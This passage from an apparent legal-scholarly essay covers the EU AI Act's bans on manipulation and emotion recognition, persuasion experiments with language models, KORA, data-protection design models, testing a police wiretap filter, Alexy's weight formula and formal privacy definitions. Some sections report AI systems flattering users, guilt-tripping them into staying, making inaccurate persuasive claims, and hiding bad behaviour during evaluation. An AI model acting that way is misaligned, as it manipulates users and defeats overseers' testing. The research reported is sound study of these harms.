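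A developer can usually tell from a device's sensors whether it produces neural data, which is easier than deciding whether a conversation impairs someone's judgement. But California's neural-data rule doesn't cover moods inferred from browsing, however accurate the inference, and it wouldn't apply to a headset that altered moods without recording anything.

### Experiments on persuasion

The closest available evidence on material distortion comes from studies measuring how far language models change people's opinions. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate set topics online against another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale before and after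 the debate.

With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who lacked it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%. If the two had otherwise been equally persuasive, GPT-4 would have won 64.4% of the debates that had a winner. Without personal information, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than people were.

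Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran much larger experiments. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and the researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Personalisation added less than one point on average. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. The most successful instruction was to supply many facts.

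The most persuasive combination of methods shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of the factual claims it produced were inaccurate, compared with 16% across the conditions tested. In a follow-up on conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other on personalisation, because Salvi and colleagues compared a personalised model with a human, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised with unpersonalised models. The second study is larger and is better evidence of the effect of personalisation itself. It suggests that a political chatbot would keep most of its persuasive power without personal data.

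In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), about 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Harris or Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

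### Tests for manipulative behaviour

A model can persuade users without manipulating them, so other researchers examine the methods models use. *DarkBench*, by Kran and colleagues (2025), uses 660 prompts to test for six undesirable patterns, including flattery, attempts to keep users talking and favouring the developer's own products. Other language models graded the answers of 14 models and found such patterns in 48% of conversations on average.

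*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In over a third of 1,200 farewells, the apps used a tactic such as appealing to guilt or the fear of missing out. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. This is better evidence of distorted behaviour than a change of opinion would be, because participants had said they were leaving and then stayed. The harm from a few extra messages is hardly significant, but it could become so over months.

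Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested a model's manipulative methods and their effects in conversations about public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. When instructed to manipulate, the model did so and changed some participants' beliefs and behaviour. But the frequency of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well they worked, and results differed between topics and countries. A developer therefore cannot assume that halving the number of manipulative sentences halves their effect, or that a test on finance in Britain predicts the effect of health advice in India.

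Any such test can also miss behaviour that appears only after release. The European Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include a system that detects when it is being evaluated, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it later.

### What the measurements leave out

People in these experiments had agreed to take part, so the results provide little evidence about influence without consent. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid this problem by secretly posting more than a thousand AI-written comments in a Reddit debate forum from late 2024 to early 2025. Some comments were tailored to personal traits that another model had guessed from users' posts. The experiment was more realistic because it exposed people to the covert influence that a ban on manipulation is meant to prevent. After protests from the forum's members and moderators, the researchers decided not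 to publish the results.

Concealment is easier to study, but it does not necessarily affect how much opinions shift. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) tested AI-written policy messages on about 1,600 Americans. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, and labelling them as AI-written made no significant difference. A label may therefore not protect readers' judgement, even though it respects their right to know the source.

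An average also does not show how much a given person was affected. If 100 people move 10 points on average, all of them may have moved 10 points, or ten may have moved 100 points while the rest did not move, which is much more worrying for those ten. Researchers cannot directly measure the effect on one person, because they can observe each person only with the conversation or without it. The guidelines' reference to an "average individual" makes group results more useful to an authority, but the ban still requires a link to significant harm. Few ethics committees would let researchers cause such harm deliberately, so evidence for that link has to come mainly from incidents and complaints.

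### Does the harm threshold leave too much lawful?

Teo (2024), in *How to think about freedom of thought (and opinion)*, argues that manipulation must be judged objectively, not by its subjective effects on individuals. On that view, a hidden attack on someone's judgement is wrong even if it fails or benefits them. Yildirim-Vranckaert and Hyzen, in *Untouched minds in a tangled web*, trace the weakness of current law to an old assumption that the mind is largely immune to outside influence. They define mental autonomy as people's capacity to govern their own thinking without illegitimate external influence. Article 5 protects that capacity only when its loss leads to further harm.

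One reply is that a ban with fines of up to 7% of turnover should cover only the worst cases, and milder laws cover the rest. This works fairly well in commerce. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm, so an authority can act against a shopping assistant that tricks customers into spending 20 euros more.

The reply is weaker for politics. Suppose a campaign group offers a chatbot that gives every voter the same stream of persuasive but partly false claims. Consumer law does not apply because the group is not selling anything, and Article 25 does not apply because it does not run a platform. Data protection law barely applies because the chatbot does not tailor its claims to personal data. Article 5 applies only if voters are likely to suffer significant harm. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues found that this kind of persuasion works well without personalisation.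 Closing the gap would be risky because a government could use a ban on misleading political chatbots against its critics.

### Are the terms too vague to build to?

The other criticism is that a developer cannot program "appreciably impair" or "significant harm". The guidelines sometimes make this worse by describing personalised manipulation as influencing people's choices "to a point of creating significant harm". This mixes the technique with its result, so a developer must predict what will happen to the reader before judging whether a tailored message is manipulative.

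Defenders can point out that courts have applied an equally abstract standard, the average consumer, for decades. Companies also do not need to know exactly where the boundary is if they stay well clear of it. The European Commission recommends disclosing how a system works and what its limits are, giving users control, and following professional standards for safe development. It also expects chatbot providers to build in safeguards before release.

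A team can apply these recommendations by, for example, measuring how often a companion app uses guilt when users say goodbye, setting a limit, and blocking any release that exceeds it. But the company would have chosen that limit itself, and an authority could still find that the app had caused significant harm. The precautions would help the company's defence but would not guarantee that it had complied with the law.

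The ban on emotion recognition is easier to design for than the ban on manipulation, because a developer can remove the function that infers emotions from faces or voices. A supplier that keeps the function for lawful uses may not know whether a customer is using it on shoppers or on staff. The Commission expects such suppliers to prohibit unlawful uses in their terms and to act if they learn that a customer is breaking those terms.

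## Turning a right into a design requirement

A supplier can comply with the ban on emotion recognition at work by removing that function, because the legislature has named it. The Basic Law is less specific, so someone has to work out what informational self-determination means for a particular database before anyone can build or test it. Lawyers and computer scientists have developed methods for this, and EU law increasingly obliges companies and authorities to do such work.

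### KORA and the secret ballot

The German method KORA takes its name from the German for "concretisation of legal requirements". Provet, a research group on constitution-compatible technology now at the University of Kassel, has developed it since the early 1990s. Simić-Draws, Neumann and colleagues (2013), in *Holistic and Law Compatible IT Security Evaluation*, describe four steps that start from a legal provision:

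1. Lawyers derive legal requirements. They identify what the provision protects in social life and consider how the technology could help or harm it.
2. They refine these into criteria, which describe how the technology can meet the requirements without committing anyone to a particular solution.
3. Lawyers and engineers translate the criteria into technical goals, which are basic functions described in engineers' language.
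4. They develop design proposals, which are concrete ways of reaching the goals.

The paper's example is online voting. Article 38(1) of the Basic Law requires parliamentary elections to be secret. The legal requirement that follows is an "indeterminable choice", which means that only the voter may be able to connect a vote with the person who cast it, and nobody may learn interim results while others are still voting. This leads to three criteria. The content of the votes must remain unknown until the election ends, the link between voter and vote must remain unknown after that, and the system must process as little personal data as possible.

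The constitution does not state how long the link between a voter and their vote must stay hidden. Simić-Draws and colleagues reason that someone who discovers how a person voted could pressure them at later elections, so the secrecy should last at least as long as the voter lives. This gives engineers a usable requirement, which encryption that experts expect to hold for ten years would not meet. The system needs anonymisation that can resist attacks for a human lifetime.

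Immediately cutting the link between voter and vote gives the best secrecy, but it may prevent voters from checking later that the system processed their vote correctly. KORA exposes this conflict but does not resolve it. Teams have to go back and forth between KORA's steps, because a technical difficulty at the end can show that a criterion was too strict or too vague.

Engineers can also decide a legal question without noticing. Security specialists usually list the threats a product must withstand and assume that other threats need no defence. If they assume that people voting at home are alone, they need not protect the vote from a husband watching the screen. Ballot secrecy covers that situation too, so Simić-Draws and colleagues want lawyers to review any assumption that a threat can be ignored.

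They contrast their approach with the work of Breaux and colleagues, who converted a US law on health data into formal statements of rights, obligations and constraints. That conversion runs in one direction, from the legal text to the software. It suits a detailed statute better than a constitutional right, whose content comes mostly from interpretation.

KORA also aims to do more than avoid violations. In his slides *Das Demokratie-Verständnis der Verfassung*, the legal scholar Alexander Roßnagel lists improving the conditions for exercising basic rights as one goal of constitution-compatible design. A design proposal may therefore exceed the legal minimum. That gives a developer some protection if courts become stricter, but the developer cannot tell from the proposal alone which parts the law requires.

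### The Standard Data Protection Model

KORA has to be applied afresh to each technology. Germany's data protection authorities wanted a method they could apply to any processing of personal data and that would lead different authorities to the same result. Their joint body, the Datenschutzkonferenz, approved a trial version in November 2016, with Bavaria abstaining. The current version, *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2024), groups the GDPR's requirements under seven protection goals. The table applies these goals to an invented credit agency.

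| Protection goal | Example of a check |
| --- | --- |
| Data minimisation | The agency stores no data that its score does not need |
| Availability | Staff can restore the records after a server fails |
| Integrity | Nobody can change an entry unnoticed |
| Confidentiality | Employees without permission cannot open a customer's file |
| Unlinkability | The marketing department cannot search data collected for credit checks |
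| Transparency | The agency can show where each entry came from |
| Intervenability | Staff can correct an entry and overturn an automated refusal |

In information security, availability, integrity and confidentiality protect an organisation's data against outsiders and accidents. In the model, they protect the people the data describes, sometimes against the organisation itself. An agency with excellent security would still fail on unlinkability if it let its marketing staff search credit records.

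The model's catalogue lists measures for each goal, which an auditor can compare with what the organisation has done. By 2021 the model contained 65 generic measures and about 400 specific ones, according to ULD (2025), the data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein. The body that coordinates public IT in Germany has recommended the model to the country's administration since 2020.

The catalogue makes auditing more uniform, but it applies only after a legal judgment that the organisation has a legitimate purpose and a valid legal basis. Hesse could have used the model to help design the platform only after a valid law had settled whether its police may analyse data before there is an identifiable danger.

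Judgment is also needed afterwards, because the goals can be met to different degrees and can conflict. Logging every search, for example, makes misuse easier to detect but also creates a record of how employees work. The Datenschutzkonferenz describes the goals as "optimisation requirements", the term Alexy uses for constitutional principles. *The Standard Data Protection Model* (2016), the English translation of the Datenschutzkonferenz's trial version, states that the duty to implement the goals is not absolute. How far an organisation must go depends on the risk to the people concerned, the expense and the state of the art. Proportionality therefore applies again at the level of individual measures, where an IT department may be responsible for assessing it.

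### Stakeholders and assurance cases

*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020), which predates the AI Act, describes an approach that relies less on lawyers. It uses a values hierarchy, a diagram that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel described in 2013. A value stands at the top, norms that express it come below, and each norm leads to design requirements. In the paper's example, the people affected by a system might decide that privacy means informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. The developer then builds a consent form on which users must actively opt in, and protects confidentiality with encryption that allows calculations on data without decrypting it.

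Aizenberg and van den Hoven stress that the steps are not deductive. An opt-in form does not follow logically from the concept of privacy, and the same three norms might be insufficient or irrelevant in another setting. The hierarchy records the reason for each requirement, so that people who disagree can point to the step they reject. The process can also lead to a decision not to use AI, if no available design supports the norms well enough.

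Aizenberg and van den Hoven deliberately treated rights as moral values, separately from how courts interpret them. This allows requirements that go beyond current law, but it is a weak basis for a constitutional constraint. Liberty rights also protect people whom the rest of a group would overrule. If nine out of ten stakeholders accept a police database, the tenth still has a right to informational self-determination. The two researchers themselves left open who chooses the stakeholders, how to tell whether those stakeholders agree, and whether an outside body should certify the process.

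*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) adds a way to argue that a finished system protects a right. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the proposal for the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights. After assessing a system's effects on rights, the developer prepares an assurance case, a structured argument that states the goals, the properties the system needs to reach them, and the evidence that it has those properties. For ballot secrecy, the evidence might include the results of an attempt by outside experts to link votes to voters. A reader can then challenge the evidence or argue that the property is not enough to protect the right.

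### Duties to design for rights

Article 25 of the GDPR makes some of this work compulsory. Organisations that decide why and how to process personal data must adopt suitable technical and organisational measures to put data protection principles, including purpose limitation, into effect. They must do this when they plan the processing and keep the measures in place while it runs. In choosing the measures, they may consider cost, the state of the art and the risks. Default settings must limit processing to the data necessary for each purpose, which applies to the amount of data, the extent of processing, the storage period and the number of people with access. Any optional processing beyond this must stay off until the person switches it on.

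The article does not directly bind a company that only sells software to others, although its customers will need software they can use lawfully. The GDPR does not cover the prevention and prosecution of crime, so police work falls under a parallel EU directive from 2016, which contains a similar duty in its Article 20. Neither provision prescribes a method. *Privacy by Design* (2025) criticises developers' ad hoc ways of deriving requirements from the GDPR and proposes a systematic procedure for incorporating legal knowledge into software specifications.

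The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many tools for policing, credit scoring and recruitment. Their providers must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. They must also check the quality of training data, document the system, build in logging, give users instructions, allow for human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security. Under Article 9, providers must test a system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they define beforehand. The act does not set these thresholds and requires only that the remaining risk be acceptable.

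Article 27 concerns the organisations that use such systems. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance must assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment has to cover:

- how, how long and how often they will use the system
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm they might suffer
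- how humans will oversee it
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The organisation must then notify the supervisory authority of the results. A welfare office could use KORA or an assurance case for the assessment, but it could also fill in a form with general statements. Article 27 sets no level of harm at which the office must abandon its plan, so the assessment informs a decision about proportionality but does not replace it.

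### Missing standards

Engineers are supposed to find the detail in harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a high-risk system conforms to a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may meet those requirements in another way, but must then show that they have done so.

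The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

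The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act, such as credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Companies have more time but still little concrete guidance. A quality management standard can require a provider to assign responsibilities and keep records, but a provider could follow it perfectly and still not know how many wrong matches a passenger screening system is allowed to produce.

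### Who should settle questions about rights?

Critics doubt that standards bodies should answer such questions. CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards organisations, and many of the experts on their committees work for companies that will have to follow the standards. These experts know how to test whether a machine guard works, but they have no special training in weighing privacy against security, and voters cannot remove them. Civil society groups may take part, but few can afford to send someone to years of meetings. Outsiders also find the committees' work hard to follow. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

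Defenders reply that standards are voluntary and that the legislature has already made the basic choices. The Commission requests the standards, checks them before publishing the reference, and can write common specifications itself if the standards bodies fail. The Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. In 2024, in a case mainly about toy safety, it held that the public interest in reading them can override the standards bodies' commercial interest. Someone also has to specify how to test software, and parliaments are even less able to do that than engineers.

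This reply works for methods of measurement. A committee can competently define how to draw a test sample, what a log must contain or how to calculate an error rate. The reply works less well for deciding what error rate people must accept. Small companies will seldom risk departing from a standard, so a limit in a voluntary document can become binding in practice. If the standard instead requires each provider to set its own limit, a company decides how much risk to other people's rights is acceptable.

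The German judgment on police data reserves the choice of data and methods to parliament and leaves only technical details to ministries and the police. It concerned state surveillance and did not mention standards, but it suggests how to divide decisions between legislation and standards. Compliance with a standard also cannot protect a police platform from review under the Basic Law, because the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements of the AI Act.

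### One requirement from the constitution to the test

In the Hessian case, the Federal Constitutional Court's interim rules barred the use of phone surveillance data in precautionary analysis, but the police case management system did not label records by origin. The table shows how a team might implement that rule at each level of KORA, with a test added at the end.

| Level | Content | What people still have to decide |
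| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal provision | Informational self-determination, under Article 2(1) with Article 1(1) of the Basic Law | Which new uses of data the state can justify |
| Legal requirement | Purpose limitation: no wiretap data in searches before there is an identifiable danger | Which other sources are equally intrusive |
| Criterion | The origin of data stays recognisable, and the purpose of a search determines which data it can reach | Whether a detective's summary of a call counts as wiretap data |
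| Technical goal | Every record has a label, and the query engine withholds wiretap records from precautionary searches | How to treat old records without a label |
| Design proposal | The database rejects new records without a label, copies inherit labels, and officers must select a purpose before searching | Who checks that the selected purpose is true |
| Test | Testers plant fictional wiretap records and run 10,000 precautionary queries | How much risk of failure is acceptable |

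When people use their GDPR right to restrict the processing of their data, the organisation has to mark the data, and the Datenschutzkonferenz insists that the mark must technically prevent any further use that is not allowed. A red warning on an officer's screen would not be enough. The same reasoning applies to wiretap labels, so the query engine must enforce them.

The engine has to filter out wiretap records before it looks for connections. Suppose a tapped phone call is the only evidence that two men know each other. If the engine first searches all records for connections and then hides the call, the officer may still see a line between the two names. The engine also should not display a message such as "three results hidden", since that reveals that the police have tapped someone's phone.

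Old records without labels are harder to handle. If the engine treats them all as wiretap data, it protects the people in them but also hides thousands of harmless burglary reports. If it treats them as ordinary data, it will let some tapped calls through. The safer default is to withhold them until someone has checked and labelled them, which could take the police years. Parliament would have to accept the risk that a clue that could prevent a crime may be among the hidden records.

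Two gaps remain even if the engine works perfectly. A detective may listen to a call and type its content into an ordinary case note, which then gets the wrong label. An officer may claim an identifiable danger to unlock the wiretap data. Software can require the officer to write down the facts behind the claim and can log the search for a supervisor, but it cannot verify the facts.

The fictional records should contain names and phone numbers that appear nowhere else, so that testers notice immediately if the engine has used one of the records. The testers should also repeat some queries with an identifiable danger as the purpose. The law allows the use of wiretap data in that case, so the planted records must appear. Without this second check, an engine that never returned results would pass.

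### Zero failures in 10,000 queries

Suppose the engine withholds the planted records in all 10,000 precautionary queries. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If the engine fails with probability *p* on each query, and the queries are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The highest failure rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

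(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

The Hessian police used their platform in about 14,000 cases a year. With one query per case, a failure rate of 0.03% would mean

14,000 × 0.0003 ≈ 4 failures a year.

Counting only the roughly 12,000 precautionary cases gives 3.6 failures a year. But an investigation may involve dozens of queries, and the number of failures would rise accordingly. Four a year is also an upper limit, not a forecast, since the engine may never fail.

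More testing lowers the limit. After about 42,000 queries without a failure, the testers could be 95% confident that the engine would fail no more than once a year on average. They would need about 820,000 to show with the same confidence that the chance of any failure in a year is at most 5%. A computer can run that many queries, so the number of queries is not the main obstacle.

Making the queries independent and typical of real police work is much harder. If a programmer generates all 10,000 from one template, the queries may test the same few lines of code repeatedly. Software often fails systematically. For example, an engine that does not recognise the label on recordings from another German state will fail on every one of them. If the testers planted no such recording, even a million queries would not reveal the fault. A software update can also make the old result worthless.

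Engineers therefore often use another approach, which Simić-Draws and colleagues call deterministic. The engineers list the threats that a system must withstand, such as a missing label, a copied file or a failed update, and require a defence against each. The list gives an auditor something clear to check. The remaining risk comes from unlisted threats and failed defences. A police platform needs both approaches, because random queries can uncover threats missing from the list, and the list covers rare situations that random queries might never reach.

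Neither approach establishes whether four failures a year are acceptable. As Simić-Draws and colleagues point out, a probability alone does not show what the law tolerates. Determining that requires a legal threshold, which the law usually does not provide, even where it demands "secure" processing.

A right to complete certainty would prevent the police from storing wiretap data in any searchable system, and German courts have not recognized such a right. Even the absolute protection of the core area of private life requires investigators only to make feasible efforts to avoid collecting intimate data. People who searched paper files by hand also made mistakes, probably more often than once in 3,000 searches.

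A right belongs to each person separately. If a woman's call to her brother turns up in a precautionary search, she has suffered an interference that no law permits, and the thousands of searches that worked correctly do not justify it. A failure rate also does not measure what each failure exposes. Exposing four phone numbers that an officer ignores is less serious than exposing one intimate conversation that brings the police to her home.

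Courts can accommodate both points by judging the system's operation separately from each failure. The state may be allowed to run a system that could fail four times a year, but each failure would still be unlawful. Whether the state may run it depends on necessity. If the police could easily find and repair more faults, they cannot defend the remaining risk as unavoidable. They certainly cannot release an engine with a known fault just because its failures stay below a quota.

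The police must also be able to correct a failure. The system should log which records each search used, so that an auditor can later find a tapped call among them. The police then have to delete the result, drop any lead that came from it and repair the fault. Developers can also test this process by letting a fictional call through and measuring how long anyone takes to notice.

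## Can a right serve as a specification?

The wiretap filter was comparatively easy to specify because the Federal Constitutional Court had already said which data a particular kind of search must not use. A bolder proposal is to treat the constitutional right to informational self-determination itself as a specification, a set of design requirements complete enough for developers to build and test a system against. Developers would then respect the right by meeting those requirements.

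The proposal responds to a real problem. As Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, point out, people often cannot detect or prove the harm that an automated decision has done them, so a right to sue afterwards protects them poorly. The argument for the proposal needs five premises:

1. The right has settled content for the class of cases in which people will use the system.
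2. Engineers can express that content as a property of the system.
3. Someone can check for the property before anyone uses the system.
4. A system with the property respects the right.
5. Developers may properly make whatever choices remain.

If all five are true, a developer can build to a right as to any other specification.

### Does the right have settled content?

The claim that a right can serve as a specification is easiest to defend if rights are fixed limits, which the philosopher Robert Nozick called side constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives this example: A may not kill B even if that is the only way to stop W from killing X, Y and Z. On this view, the right to life limits what each person may do in pursuit of any goal, including minimizing the number of murders, and does not itself set that goal.

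Programmers make a similar distinction between an objective and a constraint. A developer could build a police platform to minimise unlawful disclosures across the whole force. The platform might then show a tapped call to an officer who has no right to see it, to expose a colleague who leaks dozens. If the developer treats the ban on unlawful disclosure as a side constraint, the platform must not show the call.

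Nozick's rights are less rigid than this suggests. He left open whether one may violate a right to avert a "catastrophic moral horror". In one chapter he also let people cross someone's boundaries without consent if they pay full compensation, though he returned to a stricter view later in the book. Calling a right a constraint also does not determine what it forbids. Nozick's constraints might all come down to a ban on aggression, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one must know what rights people have before one can say what counts as aggression.

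The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to courts balancing constitutional rights against policy goals because he wanted rights to keep strict priority. *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* (Alexy, 2003) quotes his objections. Habermas argued that a "fire wall" collapses once judges weigh rights like policy goals, because a sufficiently attractive goal can then override any right. He also argued that judges have no rational standards for the weighing, so they do it arbitrarily or out of habit, and that the results can be more or less adequate but never right or wrong. If he is correct, the rights that German courts apply have no stable content to specify.

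Alexy distinguishes rules from principles. A judge applies a rule by checking whether the facts fall under it. For example, killing a sleeping person takes advantage of a defenceless victim, which makes the killing treacherous. A treacherous killing is murder, and the punishment for murder is life imprisonment. A computer could follow these steps once people had agreed on each one. Alexy calls principles "optimisation requirements" because they require people to realise something as far as the facts and competing principles allow. In the Lüth case, after establishing that the call for a boycott was free expression and that the Civil Code limited such expression, the court still had to weigh the freedom against the limit.

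Alexy answers Habermas by pointing to the reasons judges give. In the *Titanic* case, the court called the damages a serious interference because they could discourage the magazine from continuing in its usual style. Others can dispute that reasoning, so the judgment is not mere habit. Alexy adds that rights gain strength disproportionately as an interference deepens, which restores Habermas's fire wall. This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it does not help an engineer much, because sound reasons about one magazine and one officer do not determine how software should treat the next insult.

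### Alexy's weight formula

If balancing could be reduced to arithmetic, a developer could program it. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, offers a formula that seems to do this:

weight of the right = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂)

The upper line concerns the right and the lower line the competing aim. *I*₁ is the severity of the interference, and *I*₂ is the importance of the aim, measured by how much it would suffer without the interference. Both take the value 1 for light, 2 for moderate or 4 for serious. *W* is abstract weight, which is greater for life, for instance, than for a general freedom to do as one likes. Equal abstract weights cancel out. *R* is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side: 1 if they are certain, ½ if plausible, and ¼ if merely not evidently false. The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the aim if it is below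 1. A result of exactly 1 is a tie, which leaves the legislature free to decide.

Suppose a statute lets the police search everyone's records for signs of a planned attack. The interference is serious and certain to occur. The aim of saving lives is equally important, but it is only plausible that the searches will serve it. With equal abstract weights, the result is

(4 × 1) / (4 × ½) = 4/2 = 2,

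so the right prevails. If a judge grades the same interference as moderate, the result is 2/2 = 1, and the statute survives. The software, the data and the evidence are the same in both calculations. The table gives the results for an aim of the highest importance.

| Interference | Aim served with certainty (1) | Plausibly (½) | Not evidently false (¼) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious (4) | 1, tie | 2, right prevails | 4, right prevails |
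| Moderate (2) | ½, aim prevails | 1, tie | 2, right prevails |
| Light (1) | ¼, aim prevails | ½, aim prevails | 1, tie |

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the grade of an interference from a known outcome. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis, although it considered parliament's factual assumptions only "maintainable", which corresponds to ½. Alexy infers that the ban can have been at most a moderate interference, because a serious one would have produced a result of 2. The formula can reveal that a set of judgments is inconsistent, but people have to supply the judgments. Alexy accepts this, writing that the formula's real premises "are not numbers but judgments".

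The choice of scale can also change the result. Alexy doubles the value at each step so that severe interferences count disproportionately. If the grades are numbered 1, 2 and 3 instead, the same formula gives 2 / (3 × ½) ≈ 1.33 for a moderate interference against a serious aim with reliability ½. The right then wins, whereas Alexy's numbers produce a tie. The Basic Law does not settle which numbers are correct. Thomas Riehm criticises the scale as opaque and argues that the method violates mathematical principles. Alexy presents the numbers as an illustration and thinks that law allows only crude grades.

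The formula is more useful for setting out an argument. Gorzoni's *Structuring balancing within rational standards* examines it using a case on data screening. But according to Petersen, Alexy's theory does not suitably reconstruct the decisions in which the Constitutional Court strikes down a statute, which are the ones a developer would most want to learn from.

Rights therefore have settled content where a court or parliament has weighed the competing interests and stated the result as a rule, such as the ban on wiretap data in precautionary searches. Elsewhere, Orwat and colleagues note, the law often consists of provisions that judges are meant to interpret in context after the event, and these are hard to turn into general standards in advance. Even settled content can change. A developer who relied on the 2008 judgment on number plates would have built a scanner that the same court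 treated as an interference ten years later.

### Can engineers express it as a property?

Privacy researchers have come furthest in turning a right into a specification. Their best-known definition, differential privacy, dates from 2006. An algorithm is differentially private if its results hardly depend on whether any one person's record is in the data. More exactly, for any two datasets that differ in one record, no set of results may be more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other, where ε is a number that somebody chooses. If a hospital sets ε at 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so its published statistics would have been almost as likely without a given patient's record. Statisticians achieve this by adding random noise to the results.

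The definition is exact, but data protection law does not mention ε. At ε = 5 the factor is about 148, so the algorithm satisfies the definition but protects patients poorly.

Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, started from the legal text instead. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, and its recitals mention "singling out" as one way of identifying a person. An obvious definition would be that an attacker singles someone out by finding a description that fits exactly one person in the dataset. But if the dataset contains 365 random people, the description "born on 15 March" fits exactly one of them with a probability of

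365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%.

An attacker can sometimes isolate a person by luck, without access to the data. Cohen and Nissim therefore count an attack only if it succeeds much more often than chance would predict, given how rare the attacker's description is. Hardly any group of 365 people contains a vegan, Dutch-speaking concert pianist born on 15 March. An attacker who isolates someone with that description even 10% of the time must have learned something from the published data.

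Cohen and Nissim used the definition to test k-anonymity, a common technique that blurs records until each matches at least *k* − 1 others. An advisory body of European data protection authorities had concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, whereas differential privacy might not. Cohen and Nissim reached the opposite conclusion. Suppose a hospital publishes a group of ten patients who share a very specific description. An attacker adds a random condition that fits one person in ten. The condition fits exactly one of the ten patients with a probability of 10 × (1/10) × (9/10)^9 ≈ 39%, and the combined description is so specific that it would be very unlikely to single out a patient by chance.

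Cohen and Nissim claim only that preventing singling out is necessary for data to be anonymous, so data that prevents it may still fail to be anonymous for another reason. If their definition of singling out captures what the legislature meant, this condition is enough to refute a supplier who says that k-anonymity takes its data outside the GDPR.

Researchers have had more trouble agreeing on deletion. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, and *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) proposed the first precise general definition. It compares a world in which a woman gives a company her data and later has it deleted with one in which she never gave it. The company complies if its memory and its communication with everyone else are practically the same in both. This means it may not pass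 her data on to anyone, since it could not undo this later. The GDPR is less strict. It allows some sharing and may then require the company to take reasonable steps to inform the recipients. Garg and colleagues do not present their definition as a statement of current law.

Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that this definition mixes deletion with secrecy because it requires that outsiders not learn the data once existed, and they define deletion without that requirement. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, criticize both approaches. Strict definitions like that of Garg and colleagues rule out a public bulletin board, since other people have already read the message that a user later removes. More permissive definitions accept a program that recalculates everything as if the deleted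 record had never existed, which can expose the data of people who did not ask for deletion.

Suppose five employees earn 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 euros, and a program publishes the median, 40,000. When the best-paid employee has her data deleted, the program recalculates from the remaining four salaries and publishes the lower of the two middle values. She now sees 30,000, a colleague's salary. Cohen and colleagues also prove that for some tasks, an attacker who controls only a few records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by deleting them one by one, even though releasing a single result would have been safe. Their own definition requires that deletion requests reveal nothing about the remaining people beyond what the first result and the deleted records already revealed.

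All these definitions are precise, but a system can satisfy one and violate another. Mathematics can show the trade-offs of each, but the GDPR does not settle which one "erasure" means.

### Why fairness has resisted

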